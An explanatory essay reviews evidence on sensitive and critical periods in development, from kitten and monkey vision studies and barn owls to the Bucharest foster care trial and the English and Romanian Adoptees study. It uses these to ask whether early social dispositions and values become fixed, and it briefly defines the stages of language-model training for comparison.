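# Sensitive periods in social and emotional development as evidence on when values become fixed

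## What a sensitive period is and why early dispositions can last

A sensitive period is a limited stage of development in which experience has an unusually strong effect. The idea comes largely from studies of animals, such as ducklings that follow whatever moves past them soon after hatching and kittens that go blind in an eye kept shut for their first months. Psychologists have since applied it to how children learn language and bond with their caregivers. It also fits a common belief about character, that what people first learn about others and about what is worth wanting tends to last.

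Some early dispositions clearly last. A disposition that formed at the age of three and is still there at forty may have been fixed, so that nothing in between could have changed it, or it may have been changeable all along, and nothing happened to change it. At forty the two histories look alike. This makes it easy to confuse three claims: that early experience matters, that its effects last, and that later reinforcement (the reward or disappointment that follows behaviour) cannot change them. Good evidence for the first two leaves open whether later experience could have undone the effects.

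### Sensitive and critical periods

The usual definitions come from the neurobiologist Eric Knudsen's *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior* (2004). A sensitive period is any limited stage in which experience affects the brain unusually strongly. A critical period is a sensitive period whose effects are irreversible. An animal that had the wrong experience throughout a critical period, or none, cannot make up for it by having the right experience later. After many other sensitive periods, change remains possible. Plasticity is how much a given experience changes a brain, a disposition or (in later experiments) an artificial network. It is high during a sensitive period and lower afterwards.

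The clearest case of a critical period is the effect of closing one eye early in life. Starting in the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel stitched one eye of young kittens shut and later reopened it. Wiesel (1981) recounts in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* that kittens whose eye was closed for their first three months were blind in that eye. The cause appeared to be in the visual cortex, where most cells now responded only to the other eye. Adult cats showed no such change. In macaques, Hubel and Wiesel found that plasticity declined with age. Before six weeks, a few days of closure substantially shifted the cortex's responses toward the open eye. Over the next several months, a marked shift took several weeks of closure. In the second year any shift took months, and in adults even long closure had no effect.

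So far this shows only that timing matters. To test whether the effect could be reversed, Wiesel and his colleagues opened the deprived eye and closed the good one, so that the animal had to use the eye it could not see with. When they did this at three or six weeks of age, the cortex came to respond to the eye that had been closed first. In one monkey, they waited until it was a year old to make the switch, then kept the good eye closed for two and a half years. Nearly all the cells recorded still responded only to that eye. Although this was a single animal, the design was right for testing irreversibility because the monkey had a great deal of contrary experience, and the early effect survived it.

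Knudsen's own work on barn owls provides a contrast. Owls locate sounds using a map in the midbrain, which they calibrate against what they see. A young owl with altered hearing or vision acquires a distorted map. If normal hearing and vision return after the juvenile period, the owl can still acquire a normal map, but only if its surroundings are rich enough. Owls in individual cages stop adjusting much earlier. Similarly, juvenile songbirds that no longer learn songs from a tape recorder can still learn them from a live adult that interacts with them while singing. Studies that used only individually caged owls or tape-recorded songs would therefore have placed the end of the sensitive period too early.

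The same worry applies to the cats. Adult mice can still shift the balance between their eyes, and *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* asks whether adult cats really lack this plasticity or researchers have not yet learned how to demonstrate it. Fong, Duffy and colleagues (2021) give a partial answer in *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period*. (Amblyopia is weak vision caused by unbalanced input from the two eyes in infancy.) The researchers kept one eye of young mice shut until two weeks after the critical period had closed. Some of the mice then had the good eye stitched shut for a week, to imitate the patch that doctors put on a child's good eye. Brain responses to the weak eye improved, then declined again. Other mice received one injection of tetrodotoxin, a nerve poison that temporarily silences the retina, in the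 good eye. Their responses to the weak eye rose to normal levels and stayed there for the weeks that the experiment lasted. Cats given this kind of injection also made a lasting recovery.

In late 2025, the same laboratory reported that silencing the weak eye itself for two days evened out the balance between the eyes in adult mice, according to MIT News' *MIT study shows how vision can be rebooted in adults with amblyopia*. Nobody has yet shown that this works in people. The critical period is still real, since it took a nerve poison to do what years of ordinary seeing had failed to do in the monkey. But these results show that calling an effect "permanent" only means that none of the later experiences anyone has tried have reversed it.

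Experience, as well as age, affects when a sensitive period ends. Knudsen notes that kittens raised in total darkness can still shift the balance between their eyes much later than kittens raised in the light with one or both eyelids stitched shut. Without any relevant experience, the circuit stays changeable for longer, though the period does eventually end.

Behaviour can also recover when the brain circuits behind it do not. Wiesel describes a monkey that had one eye closed for nine days in its first month and then lived for four years with both eyes open. It seemed blind in that eye at first but slowly regained the use of it, reaching an acuity of 20/80 to 20/100, against 20/40 in the other eye. Most of the cortical cells recorded still did not respond to the eye that had been closed. Knudsen concludes more generally that higher circuits can compensate for damage in lower ones, so behaviour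 tends to hide irreversible changes in the brain. Zeanah, Gunnar and colleagues (2011), in *VI. Sensitive periods*, make the same point about children, whose intelligence and attachments probably depend on many circuits, each with its own timetable. For a question about values, behaviour ultimately matters more than circuitry, because a person has changed if their conduct and preferences have, even if some trace remains in an early circuit.

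Researchers use the term "critical period" loosely, so the word "critical" alone doesn't show that a period is critical in the strict sense. In *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019) adopt Knudsen's distinction and class forming a secure attachment as a sensitive period and imprinting in animals as a critical one. They then write "critical period" throughout because the term is popular, though they grant that nearly everything they describe is probably a sensitive period.

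### Values, social dispositions and attachment

A value is a lasting preference about what matters or how to act, which guides choices across situations. Someone who values honesty tells the truth to a friend, a customer and a tax inspector. A social disposition is a lasting tendency in how someone treats and responds to others. It need not be a value. A toddler may be wary of strangers, for example, but has no view about how people ought to treat them. The clearest evidence on sensitive periods concerns vision, hearing and birdsong. The evidence on children mostly concerns social dispositions, so drawing conclusions about values from it requires a further inference, which could be wrong.

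Attachment is a child's selective bond with a caregiver, which Nelson and colleagues say usually begins at seven to nine months. A securely attached child seeks and accepts comfort from that caregiver when distressed. *The Emergence of the Disorganized/Disoriented (D) Attachment Classification, 1979–1982* explains that John Bowlby, the British psychoanalyst who founded attachment theory, distinguished the disposition to stay close to a caregiver from the things an infant does to get close, such as crying and crawling. The behaviour can disappear with age or a change of setting while the disposition remains, and it can also continue after the disposition has gone.

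Two disorders come up repeatedly in research on neglected children. In reactive attachment disorder, a child rarely seeks or responds to comfort from anyone. In disinhibited social engagement, a child approaches strangers without the usual reserve and may go off with them. Neither is the same as insecure attachment, which is common in ordinary families. Both disorders are very rare, according to the consensus statement *Attachment Goes to Court*, and clinicians see them mostly in children who have lived in institutions. *Disorders Specifically Associated With Stress in ICD-11* notes that only a small proportion of children who receive inadequate care develop disinhibited social engagement.

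Reactive attachment disorder shows that an early start and a terrible cause do not by themselves make a disposition permanent. The disorder begins before the age of five, after extreme neglect, yet *Attachment Goes to Court* reports that the symptoms disappear in a stable home for the vast majority of children.

In research on people, rank-order stability is how far people keep their positions relative to one another on a trait between two measurements. It can be high even if everyone changes, for example when all their scores rise by a similar amount. In twin and adoption studies, the shared environment means the influences other than genes that make people raised in the same home alike.

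Researchers have also studied early and late learning in language models, which are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, one form of post-training, the model imitates example answers. Preference optimization makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. In reinforcement learning, a term psychologists also use for animals and people, behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. The learning rate is how much one experience or training step changes the learner.

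### Five causes of persistence

The most obvious reason an early disposition lasts is that plasticity falls, so the same experience changes less at forty than at four. Knudsen pictures a circuit as a ball on a landscape. During the sensitive period, experience digs a valley under the ball. Afterwards the ball can still leave the valley, but this takes extra energy, which attention, arousal or reward can provide, and keeping it from rolling back takes more. After a critical period, the ball has nowhere else to settle. Knudsen wrote in 2004 that nobody had yet demonstrated, for any circuit, the mechanism that ends a sensitive period. A regional accent is an everyday example of an early disposition that lasts, though accents sometimes drift in adults who move abroad.

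Dispositions can also last with plasticity fully intact, because later surroundings keep rewarding them. A girl who learns at home that pleasing people is rewarded may find the same at school and later at work, and she will tend to pick friends and jobs that reward it. Thirty years later she is still eager to please, although she has been learning the whole time, because everything she learned agreed with what she already believed.

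An early disposition can also last because the person never tries the alternative. A boy whose parents ignored his requests for help stops asking. His teachers and friends might have helped him, but he doesn't ask them either, so he never finds out. He lacks evidence that others would help, so his silence doesn't show that such evidence couldn't change him.

Phobias persist in yet another way. A woman who was bitten by a dog as a child may meet friendly dogs every week as an adult. The dogs do her no harm, but every meeting frightens her, and getting away is a relief. Her early learning has changed how these meetings feel, so each one reinforces the fear. More meetings will not help unless the fear subsides, which can happen, since adults do unlearn phobias.

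Finally, later learning may build on early learning. Knudsen argues that the plasticity remaining after a sensitive period works within limits set during that period. Some of his owls learned an unusual sound map when young, in addition to the normal one, and could use it again as adults; a substantial part of the new wiring had survived. People can build much of their lives on something they learned early. A man who took up the violin at five may, by thirty, have skills, friendships and an income that depend on it. His fondness for music might itself be no harder to change than anyone else's taste, but giving up music would mean losing what he has built on it.

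These causes can work together, but they need different remedies. If plasticity has fallen, change takes more or stronger experience, and perhaps none will be enough. The girl who pleases people needs different company, and the boy who never asks needs someone to prompt him to ask. Commentators disagree about how much childhood learning becomes hard to change.

### A worked illustration

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how two of the causes can produce the same pattern. Suppose a person learned as a child to keep his troubles to himself, and let V be how much he prefers this to telling a friend. V starts at 1. In his adult life, keeping quiet no longer has any advantage, so its reward relative to telling a friend is 0. He can discover this only by telling a friend, and each time he does counts as one trial.

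A simple learning rule moves V part of the way towards the reward at each trial, and the learning rate sets how large a part:

new V = V + learning rate × (reward − V)

With a reward of 0, each trial multiplies V by (1 − learning rate), so after *n* trials V is (1 − learning rate)ⁿ. We can compare three people over twenty occasions when they could have told a friend, and then over twenty more when somebody makes them do it.

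| Person | Learning rate | Trials in the first 20 occasions | V after 20 occasions | V after 20 forced trials more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns fast, always tries | 0.1 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Learns slowly, always tries | 0.005 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Learns fast, hardly ever tries | 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

After the first twenty occasions, the slow learner and the person who hardly ever tries have each kept nine tenths of the childhood preference. A survey that measured only V at this point could not show which of them was hard to change. The forced trials show the difference, leaving V at 0.82 for the slow learner and 0.11 for the person who hardly ever tries.

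The slow learner can still change, but he would need about 420 trials to get down to the 0.12 that the fast learner reached in twenty. A critical period in the strict sense would correspond to a learning rate of exactly 0. With any noise in the measurement, rates of 0 and 0.005 would be difficult to tell apart over twenty trials, so the failure of a short intervention is weak evidence that a disposition is fixed.

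The reward of 0 matters as much as the number of trials. If the person's friends respond badly to confidences, the reward for keeping quiet stays near 1, and so does V, at any learning rate. The same happens if his friends are kind but he finds each conversation mortifying, as with the woman and the dogs. In neither case do the conversations count as contrary experience under the rule, however many he is made to have.

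To show that a disposition is fixed, then, researchers must show that it survives sustained contrary experience, not just that it persists. The learner has to feel the experience as contrary, and it has to last long enough for a slow learner to change. Wiesel could impose two and a half years of such experience on a monkey, but nobody can do that to a child for an experiment, so the human evidence has to come mostly from children whose surroundings changed sharply for other reasons.

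## The Bucharest trial of foster care

In one such change, made deliberately, a team led by American researchers moved young children in Bucharest from institutions to foster families, and chose at random which children would go. The institutions had filled up under Nicolae Ceaușescu, who led Romania from 1965 to 1989 and tried to force population growth in a very poor country. By 1989 they held more than 170,000 children. *The Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (Wade, Parsons and colleagues, 2022) describes the conditions as gross psychosocial neglect, with too many children, too few staff and little attention to each child's needs. Even children who had enough to eat could lack a particular adult to turn to.

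### How the trial worked

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2000, when the Romanian official responsible for child protection wanted data on alternatives to institutions. Foster care had only recently become legal and hardly existed in the city, so the team had to build a network first.

King and colleagues (2023) report in *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* that the team screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 with medical conditions that severely impair development, such as genetic syndromes. The other 136 were 6 to 31 months old, and their parents had abandoned them at or shortly after birth. The researchers assigned the children to groups by drawing their identifiers from a hat, keeping siblings together. Sixty-eight children went to foster care and 68 to "care as usual", which at first generally meant staying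 in the institution. For comparison, the team recruited 72 children of the same ages who had always lived with families in Bucharest.

The trial's foster care was better than most. The 56 foster families received a monthly stipend equal to the country's average income per head, and Romanian law required one parent to stay at home. Social workers visited regularly, a paediatrician was on call, and the team encouraged foster parents to commit emotionally to the child. The researchers assessed the children at 30, 42 and 54 months. The trial then formally ended and the Romanian government took over support of the foster families, but the team assessed the children again at 8, 12 and 16–18 years.

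The lottery matters because children do not usually leave institutions at random. Adoptive parents may pick the child who smiles at them, and officials may place the healthiest children first. If the children who left early do better later, nobody can tell whether the family helped or they would have done better anyway. The study of Romanian children adopted into British families has the same problem, because nobody assigned those children at random. In Bucharest, the two groups started out alike in cognitive functioning, physical growth and the share of their lives spent in an institution. On average, they should also have been alike in things nobody measured, including their genes.

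To keep this advantage, the researchers compare the children by the group they were randomly assigned to, wherever they later lived. Comparing 16-year-olds who live in families with 16-year-olds who live in institutions would reintroduce selection bias. Random assignment still can't show which part of foster care made the difference, because the children gained a devoted adult, more conversation and a new home all at once.

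An obvious objection to the study is that it left 68 children in institutions despite psychologists' decades of evidence against institutional care. In its defence, the city had almost no foster care, and the team never kept a child in an institution for the sake of the study. Child protection authorities made all later decisions about where the children lived. Niu, Buzzell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* that children in the care-as-usual group could leave for adoption, government foster care or their biological parents whenever the chance arose. The children's legal guardians gave consent, and the researchers' universities and the local child protection commissions approved the work. Ethicists have since debated the study widely.

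### What foster care changed

King and colleagues pooled 7,088 scores from nearly twenty years of assessments. Because the tests changed as the children grew, the researchers put every score on a common scale, measured in standard deviations among the children who took the same test at the same age. The figures below (β in their notation) are differences between the two groups, averaged over all ages. A negative figure for symptoms means the foster care group had fewer of them.

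| Outcome | Gap, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive attachment disorder symptoms | −0.61 | −0.81 to −0.39 |
| Disinhibited social engagement symptoms | −0.35 | −0.56 to −0.15 |
| Internalizing problems (anxiety, low mood) | −0.22 | −0.42 to −0.03 |
| Externalizing problems (aggression, defiance) | −0.15 | −0.32 to 0.05 |
| ADHD symptoms | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.15 |
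| IQ | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Physical growth | 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 |

Foster care clearly reduced symptoms of both attachment disorders and, to a lesser extent, internalizing problems. It had no clear overall effect on ADHD or externalizing problems, though its effect on externalizing problems grew from close to zero in young children to moderate by adolescence. Caregivers supplied most of the symptom reports, and King and colleagues acknowledge that a foster mother may describe her child more favorably than institutional staff would. Such bias can't explain the gap in IQ, which was measured with tests.

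Reactive attachment disorder responded significantly more to foster care than disinhibited social engagement did. The gap in reactive symptoms between the foster care and care-as-usual groups was largest in the early years. It was smaller, though still present, in adolescence, when many of the care-as-usual children had families too. This pattern would be expected if joining a family relieves the disorder at any age. Scores on this scale can't prove that, because they show only the difference between the groups, not whether either group improved. The gap in disinhibited behaviour was about the same at every age.

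The trial didn't test why the two disorders differ, but the causes of persistence described earlier suggest a possible reason. A child with reactive attachment disorder doesn't seek comfort and so, like the boy who never asks for help, doesn't find out whether it would come. A foster parent who picks up the crying child without waiting to be asked gives the child the missing experience of being comforted. But strangers often smile back at a toddler who runs up to them, so that habit may still be rewarded after the child has a parent at home.

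Disinhibited behaviour becomes less common with time, especially once the deprivation ends. But Guyon-Harris, Humphreys and colleagues, in *Disinhibited Social Engagement Disorder in Early Childhood Predicts Reduced Competence*, found that early signs of it in the Bucharest children were associated with poorer functioning in early adolescence, so it may harm a child even if it later fades.

### Earlier and later family care

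By the age of 18, all but 13 of the care-as-usual children had moved into families. According to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, most had remained in institutions through the age of five, and by about age 12 the share of their lives the children had spent in an institution ranged from 4% to 100%. The gaps that remain in adolescence are therefore largely between children who got a family early and children who got one later. These gaps do not by themselves show that the second group missed a sensitive period.

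The gap between the groups may reflect a sensitive period, but it could also appear without one, because the foster care group had more years of family life. The quality of care also continued to differ. *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* (Hare, Psouni and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings of the care each group received at five ages. The foster care group was ahead by 1.12 standard deviations at 54 months and by 0.82 at 12 years. Part of the difference at 12 arose because some of the care-as-usual children were still in institutions. The care-as-usual group as a whole had not yet received care as good as the foster care group's, so its experience was a weak test of what good care could do later.

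King and colleagues suggest another possibility, that early foster care led to further good experiences. A child who arrives at school trusting adults may get on better with teachers, and so get more from them. Early foster care would then have lasting effects even if the child remained as open to change at ten as at two.

Telling these explanations apart would take a second randomized trial. Researchers would have to find children still in institutions at, for example, age six and randomly assign half of them to foster homes as good as the first ones. If those children gained nothing, the window would appear to have closed. If they gained something, but less than the toddlers had from the same number of years in a family, it would appear to have narrowed. Nobody ran that trial in Bucharest, so the data give a randomized estimate only for early family care. By ages 16–18, later family care,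 in the amount and of the quality these children actually received, had not erased the advantage of an early start. This is good evidence that early experience matters and that its effects last, but it leaves open whether better care, given later, could have closed the gap.

Some differences between the groups also appeared late. Wade and colleagues review teachers' and caregivers' ratings of self-control, meaning the ability to manage one's behaviour around others, for example by resisting pressure from friends. At eight, the foster care and care-as-usual groups did not differ. By 16, the foster care group had markedly better self-control and was no different from the children who had never lived in an institution. Ratings of general psychiatric symptoms followed a similar course, although the foster care group never fully caught up with the community children. Early placement may have had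 a delayed effect, or the difference may have come from what happened in the children's homes between eight and 16. Wade and colleagues suggest that adolescence may be a separate window for recovery.

### Age at placement

Children in the foster care group entered their new families between 7 and 33 months of age, and the researchers used this spread to look for sensitive periods. Nelson and colleagues report that foster care had its greatest effect when it began before 12 months for stereotypies (repetitive movements such as rocking), 15 months for language, 20 months for social skills as rated by teachers at age eight, and 24 months for secure attachment and for IQ at 54 months. They report that foster care also helped with psychiatric symptoms and peer competence, but they found no cut-off for either. It is a little odd that social skills have a cut-off when peer competence does not, since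 the two must overlap a good deal.

The age cut-offs are less exact than they look. The foster care group had only 68 children, so a cut-off at 24 months leaves a few dozen on each side. If the benefit of foster care declined smoothly with age, the younger children would do better on average wherever the cut-off was set, so a difference between younger and older children doesn't show that a sensitive period closed at 24 months.

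Follow-ups have since weakened the case for lasting age cut-offs. Nelson and colleagues themselves note that the effect of placement age on IQ was clear at 54 months but had disappeared by age eight. In the pooled analysis by King and colleagues, earlier placement was associated with better cognitive, physical and brain-activity scores at 42 months (β = −0.23). The association was slightly weaker at age eight (−0.18) and too weak to distinguish from zero by age 16 (−0.09). For psychiatric symptoms, it was detectable only in early childhood.

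By the assessment at 16–18, 37 of the 65 foster care children whom the team followed up were no longer living with their first foster family. Staying with that family made no detectable difference in early or middle childhood. In adolescence, however, children who had stayed scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on the combined cognitive, physical and brain measures than those who had not, and 0.25 standard deviations lower on psychiatric symptoms.

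If dispositions were fixed by the age of two or three, later moves should not have affected them much. But the lottery did not decide which children stayed with their foster families, and foster parents may give up on a child who is already struggling. King and colleagues checked for this and found that the stable and disrupted groups had looked alike at the start of the study. They still can't rule out that the children's problems led to some of the moves.

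Nelson and colleagues offer two explanations for the fading of the age effects. Years in a good family may have built up other circuits that compensate for the early damage. Or the deprivation itself may have kept the sensitive period open for longer, as darkness does in kittens, so children placed later could still catch up. At age 12, the body's response to stress was healthiest in the Bucharest children placed by 24 months, which suggests a sensitive period. Yet Wade and colleagues cite research on other adolescents who had once lived in institutions, whose blunted stress response returned to ordinary levels when they lived in good homes, possibly because of the hormonal changes of puberty.

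Some effects of placement age were still present at age 12. *Foster care promotes adaptive functioning in early adolescence* assessed the children in seven areas, including mental health, school performance and relations with family and peers, and counted children as functioning well overall if they met the standard in at least six. In the foster care group 56% did, compared with 23% of the care-as-usual group. Within the foster care group, 79% of children placed before 20 months met this threshold, compared with 46% of those placed later.

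All these comparisons have a weakness that the main trial does not, because age at placement was not randomly assigned. It depended largely on how old a child was when the study began. That is better than letting the foster parents choose, but the study had excluded children who were about to be adopted, so no family had yet taken the children still available at 30 months. The older children had also spent longer in the institution, so the effect of their age can't be separated from the effect of the extra months.

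The range of ages at placement is also narrow. Every child placed in the foster care programme was in a family by 33 months, which is early by most standards, and King and colleagues warn against reading the fading effect as a sign that early intervention is unimportant. If a sensitive period ends at age four, all the foster children were placed before it ended, so comparing them with one another would not reveal it.

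### The outcomes closest to values

None of these results concerns a value as such. The project's closest measure is of callous-unemotional traits, a pattern of little guilt and little concern for other people's feelings that psychologists regard as a precursor of psychopathy. Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015) examined these traits at age 12 in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits Following Early Deprivation in Boys*. Tulane University's *Don't want to raise a psychopath?* reports that children who had lived in institutions had higher levels of these traits than children who never had.

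The review *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* points out that children in foster care and those in care as usual did not differ significantly across the full range of scores. However, the researchers found that children in care as usual were 7.2 times as likely to score above a cut-off. Both results can be true if foster care mainly prevented extreme cases. But the groups were small, so the ratio may depend on a handful of children, and I would not rely on it much.

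The effect was stronger in boys. Boys whose caregivers had responded to their distress at 42 months were less callous at age 12, and this responsiveness, but not caregivers' warmth, explained part of the benefit of foster care. It makes some sense that a boy learns to take distress seriously when others take his seriously, but the link between responsiveness and callousness is a correlation, because the trial randomly assigned children to foster care, not to responsive caregivers.

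The same review describes an attempt to change these traits later, in a different group of foster children whose average age was nearly 15. Six weeks of compassion training made no significant difference to how callous they rated themselves. But six weeks is very short compared with years in a foster family, so this is weak evidence that callousness is fixed by 15.

Irritability, a readiness to become frustrated and angry, is less closely related to values, but the evidence on it is clearer. Niu and colleagues found that 16-year-olds in the foster care group averaged 2.59 out of 12 on an irritability questionnaire, compared with 3.82 for those in care as usual, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. The community adolescents averaged 1.29. Age at placement made no detectable difference. Adolescents were more irritable if they had spent more of their lives in institutions or were not living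 with a family at 16.

Wade and colleagues report that at age 12 the foster care group was better than the care-as-usual group at learning associations and more responsive to reward. If early deprivation makes children less sensitive to reward, it may make later reinforcement less effective for every disposition at once, much as lowering a learning rate would. This sensitivity does not seem to be fixed, since adolescents who received better care at 12 and 16 responded more to reward. However, that result is a correlation, and more responsive adolescents may also be easier to care for.

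The study by Hare and colleagues is the most relevant to early learning about other people. It tested what the adolescents expected from those close to them. The researchers asked 121 sixteen-year-olds to make up stories from lists of words, for example about a child who has to tell a parent about a maths test that went badly. Coders who did not know the adolescents' histories scored each story from 1 to 7. Stories scored high if someone notices the trouble, comforts the child and helps to put things right. A score of 4 meant that the storyteller had only the basics of this script.

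Adolescents who had never lived in an institution averaged 4.15, and those who had lived in one averaged 3.69. The two randomized groups did not differ significantly, averaging 3.79 for foster care and 3.60 for care as usual, even though the foster care group had been more securely attached at 42 months. That early gain may have faded, or it may never have extended to what this test measures. With 93 adolescents in the two groups, the trial could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

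The quality of care at ages 8 and 12 predicted the stories at 16, while quality at 30 and 42 months did not. Hare and colleagues take this to mean that later experience with caregivers gradually updates early expectations. If so, that is evidence against the idea that a child's first lessons about other people are the ones that last. However, recent measurements usually predict better than old ones, and the researchers changed how they measured care, from coding ninety minutes of video in the early years to asking staff who knew the families for an overall rating. The test may also reward children who are good at telling stories. And expecting comfort is a belief about other people, which is different from caring about them.

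### Into adulthood

Hare and another group of colleagues have since followed the participants to nearly 19. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* that they assessed the skills needed for independent life, such as communicating, getting on with people and looking after oneself. The foster care group did better than the care-as-usual group, particularly in communication and social skills. On average, its skills were typical of age 15.2, compared with 12.5 for the care-as-usual group, and both groups were well behind the community group. Care in adolescence again seems to have mattered, since its quality at 12 and 16 statistically accounted for some of the foster care group's advantage.

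Mens, Jopling and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, examined 139 of the trial's participants at an average age of 22.6, including 47 from the foster care group and 46 from care as usual. About two decades after random assignment, the foster care group had a higher body mass index and larger waists than the care-as-usual group, perhaps because children who were suddenly better fed and cared for gained weight quickly and kept gaining. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, also describes plans to study mental health and competent functioning at 21. The team does not yet appear to have published anything on what the participants, as adults, think is right or worth wanting.

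## Romanian children adopted into British families

After Ceaușescu fell in December 1989, foreign families began adopting children from Romania's institutions. The English and Romanian Adoptees study has followed 165 Romanian children who reached British families between February 1990 and September 1992. The age at which they left Romania was not randomly assigned, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than the Bucharest trial. But it is a stronger test of whether the effects of early deprivation last. Bucharest children who joined families late had, on the whole, worse care than those who joined early, while nearly all the British adoptees went to good homes and stayed in them. Researchers last assessed the British adoptees about twenty years later.

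### The children and their new families

Most of the children had entered an institution soon after birth and stayed until a British family adopted them, when they were between two weeks and 43 months old. They endured neglect, extremely poor hygiene and too little food. Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017), in *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, compare the Romanian children with 52 children who were adopted within the UK before the age of six months and had never suffered deprivation. Both groups were adopted, so adoption itself can't explain a difference between them.

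The researchers divided the Romanian children by whether they had spent more or less than six months in an institution. The long-stay group had 98 children, and the short-stay group had 67, including 21 who came straight from their family homes.

How long a child stayed in an institution depended largely on when they were born relative to the revolution, which reduces the concern that healthier or more appealing children got out sooner. A child born in 1987 was already two when foreign adoptions became common, while a child born in late 1989 was a few months old. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues found no significant difference between the short-stay and long-stay children in birthweight or in a small set of genes linked to developmental problems. Deaths may even have biased the comparison the other way. By some estimates 40% of the children in the institutions died each winter, so those who survived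 there for years may have been hardier than average. The researchers knew little about the mothers' pregnancies, but they doubt that smoking or drinking could account for differences this large.

The team visited the families when the children were 6, 11 and 15, and again when they were 22 to 25. About three quarters of each group took part in the last round, including 72 of the long-stay adoptees.

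### Outcomes at 22 to 25

The short-stay children did about as well as the UK adoptees on most measures at most ages, but the long-stay children did not. The table shows the gap between the long-stay group and the UK adoptees, in log odds. A gap of 0 means no difference, and each additional point multiplies the odds of having more symptoms (or of an IQ below 80) by about 2.7.

| Problem | Age 6 | Age 11 | Age 15 | Age 22–25 |
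|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinhibited social engagement | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Autistic-like traits | 1.4 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Inattention and overactivity | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| IQ below 80 | 4.4 | 5.4 | no estimate | 0.6 |
| Emotional problems, parents' ratings | −0.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Emotional problems, own ratings | not asked | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The estimates are rough, so small changes along a row mean little. In the first three rows, the gap was present at six and remained in adulthood. The researchers first called the autistic-like traits "quasi-autism" because at six they looked like a severe variant of autism that would fade, but the traits faded less than expected.

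The gap between the groups stayed steady even though the children changed. The long-stay children became less disinhibited between ages 6 and 11, and again between 11 and 15, but the other children were also growing more reserved. Of the long-stay adoptees who met the team's criteria for disinhibited behaviour at 15, 36% no longer met them as young adults.

IQ, by contrast, largely recovered. At 11, after seven years or more in a British family, the long-stay children were still far more likely than the UK adoptees to score below 80. A researcher who had stopped following them then would have reported a lasting impairment, but by their early twenties the difference had disappeared. The recovery was a little less complete than this cut-off suggests, since the long-stay adults had average IQs in the nineties while the others averaged 103.

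Many long-stay adoptees were struggling as adults. Thirty-six per cent were unemployed, compared with 14% of the UK adoptees, and 43% had made significant use of mental health services between the ages of 15 and 23, compared with about 10%. Yet 15 of the 72 long-stay adoptees had shown none of the core problems at any assessment, while 18 had shown at least one at every assessment. The remaining 39 had problems at some ages and not at others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that deprivation simply fixes a child's character.

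### Emotional problems that came late

At six, anxiety and low mood were no more common in the long-stay children. Parents reported a difference by 11, but the adoptees' own answers showed a large one only in adulthood. Because the effect was absent at six and marked at 24, it cannot be an early emotional disposition that persisted. Either something in between caused it, or adult life exposed a hidden vulnerability.

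Golm, Maughan and colleagues (2020), in *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety*, tested both ideas. Their evidence favoured a chain of events in which children with more autistic-like, inattentive or disinhibited behaviour at six had more months of unemployment and poorer friendships between 19 and 24, which were in turn associated with more depression and anxiety. The results on a general sensitivity to stress were inconclusive. If the links in the chain are causal, a job or a good friend might lower the risk, but the study only measured correlations.

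Rizeq, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events*, looked again at whether deprivation had made adoptees more sensitive to stress. Trouble with peers at 15 predicted later emotional problems only in adoptees who had been through long deprivation. Other kinds of misfortune, such as a bereavement, did not affect the two groups differently. The peer result was the one significant interaction out of six tested (p = 0.03), so it could easily be chance. Still, being bullied at 15 plausibly hurts more when friendships are already difficult.

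### What twenty years in a good home can test

Only one of the adoptions broke down. Most of the families were well off, nearly all the parents said at the last assessment that they gave support, and about three quarters of the adoptees in every group rated their parents as supportive. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues conclude that the harm seems "insusceptible to years of nurturance and support". That fairly describes what happened to the group as a whole, but it comes close to claiming that later experience could not have changed the outcome, which needs further argument.

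Under the simple learning rule described earlier, experience changes a preference only if its rewards contradict that preference. A loving home contradicts a child's expectation that nobody will come when he cries. Inattention and autistic-like traits are hardly preferences, so a loving home has much less to contradict in them. Good parents are usually patient with these traits, but patience doesn't train them away. A child may receive twenty years of affection and still get very little practice in the skill he lacks.

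Lasting problems may also come from injury rather than from anything the children learned, because hunger and infection can harm a young brain directly. Hunger is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Sonuga-Barke and colleagues point to similar problems among children from institutions with much better care. But the Romanian institutions deprived children of so many things at once that the British study can't separate the effects of what they learned about people from those of physical harm.

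More specific help may improve problems that family life in general did not. Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) followed the same adoptees from age 11 to young adulthood in *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopment problems*. Those who had received more professional help improved more in autistic-like traits, ADHD symptoms, disinhibited behaviour and IQ, but not in mental health. Psychological therapy was more strongly associated with improvement in ADHD symptoms and disinhibition, while special educational support was more strongly associated with improvement in autistic-like traits and IQ. Bad experiences with family and peers did not predict the course of these problems after adjustment for the other factors.

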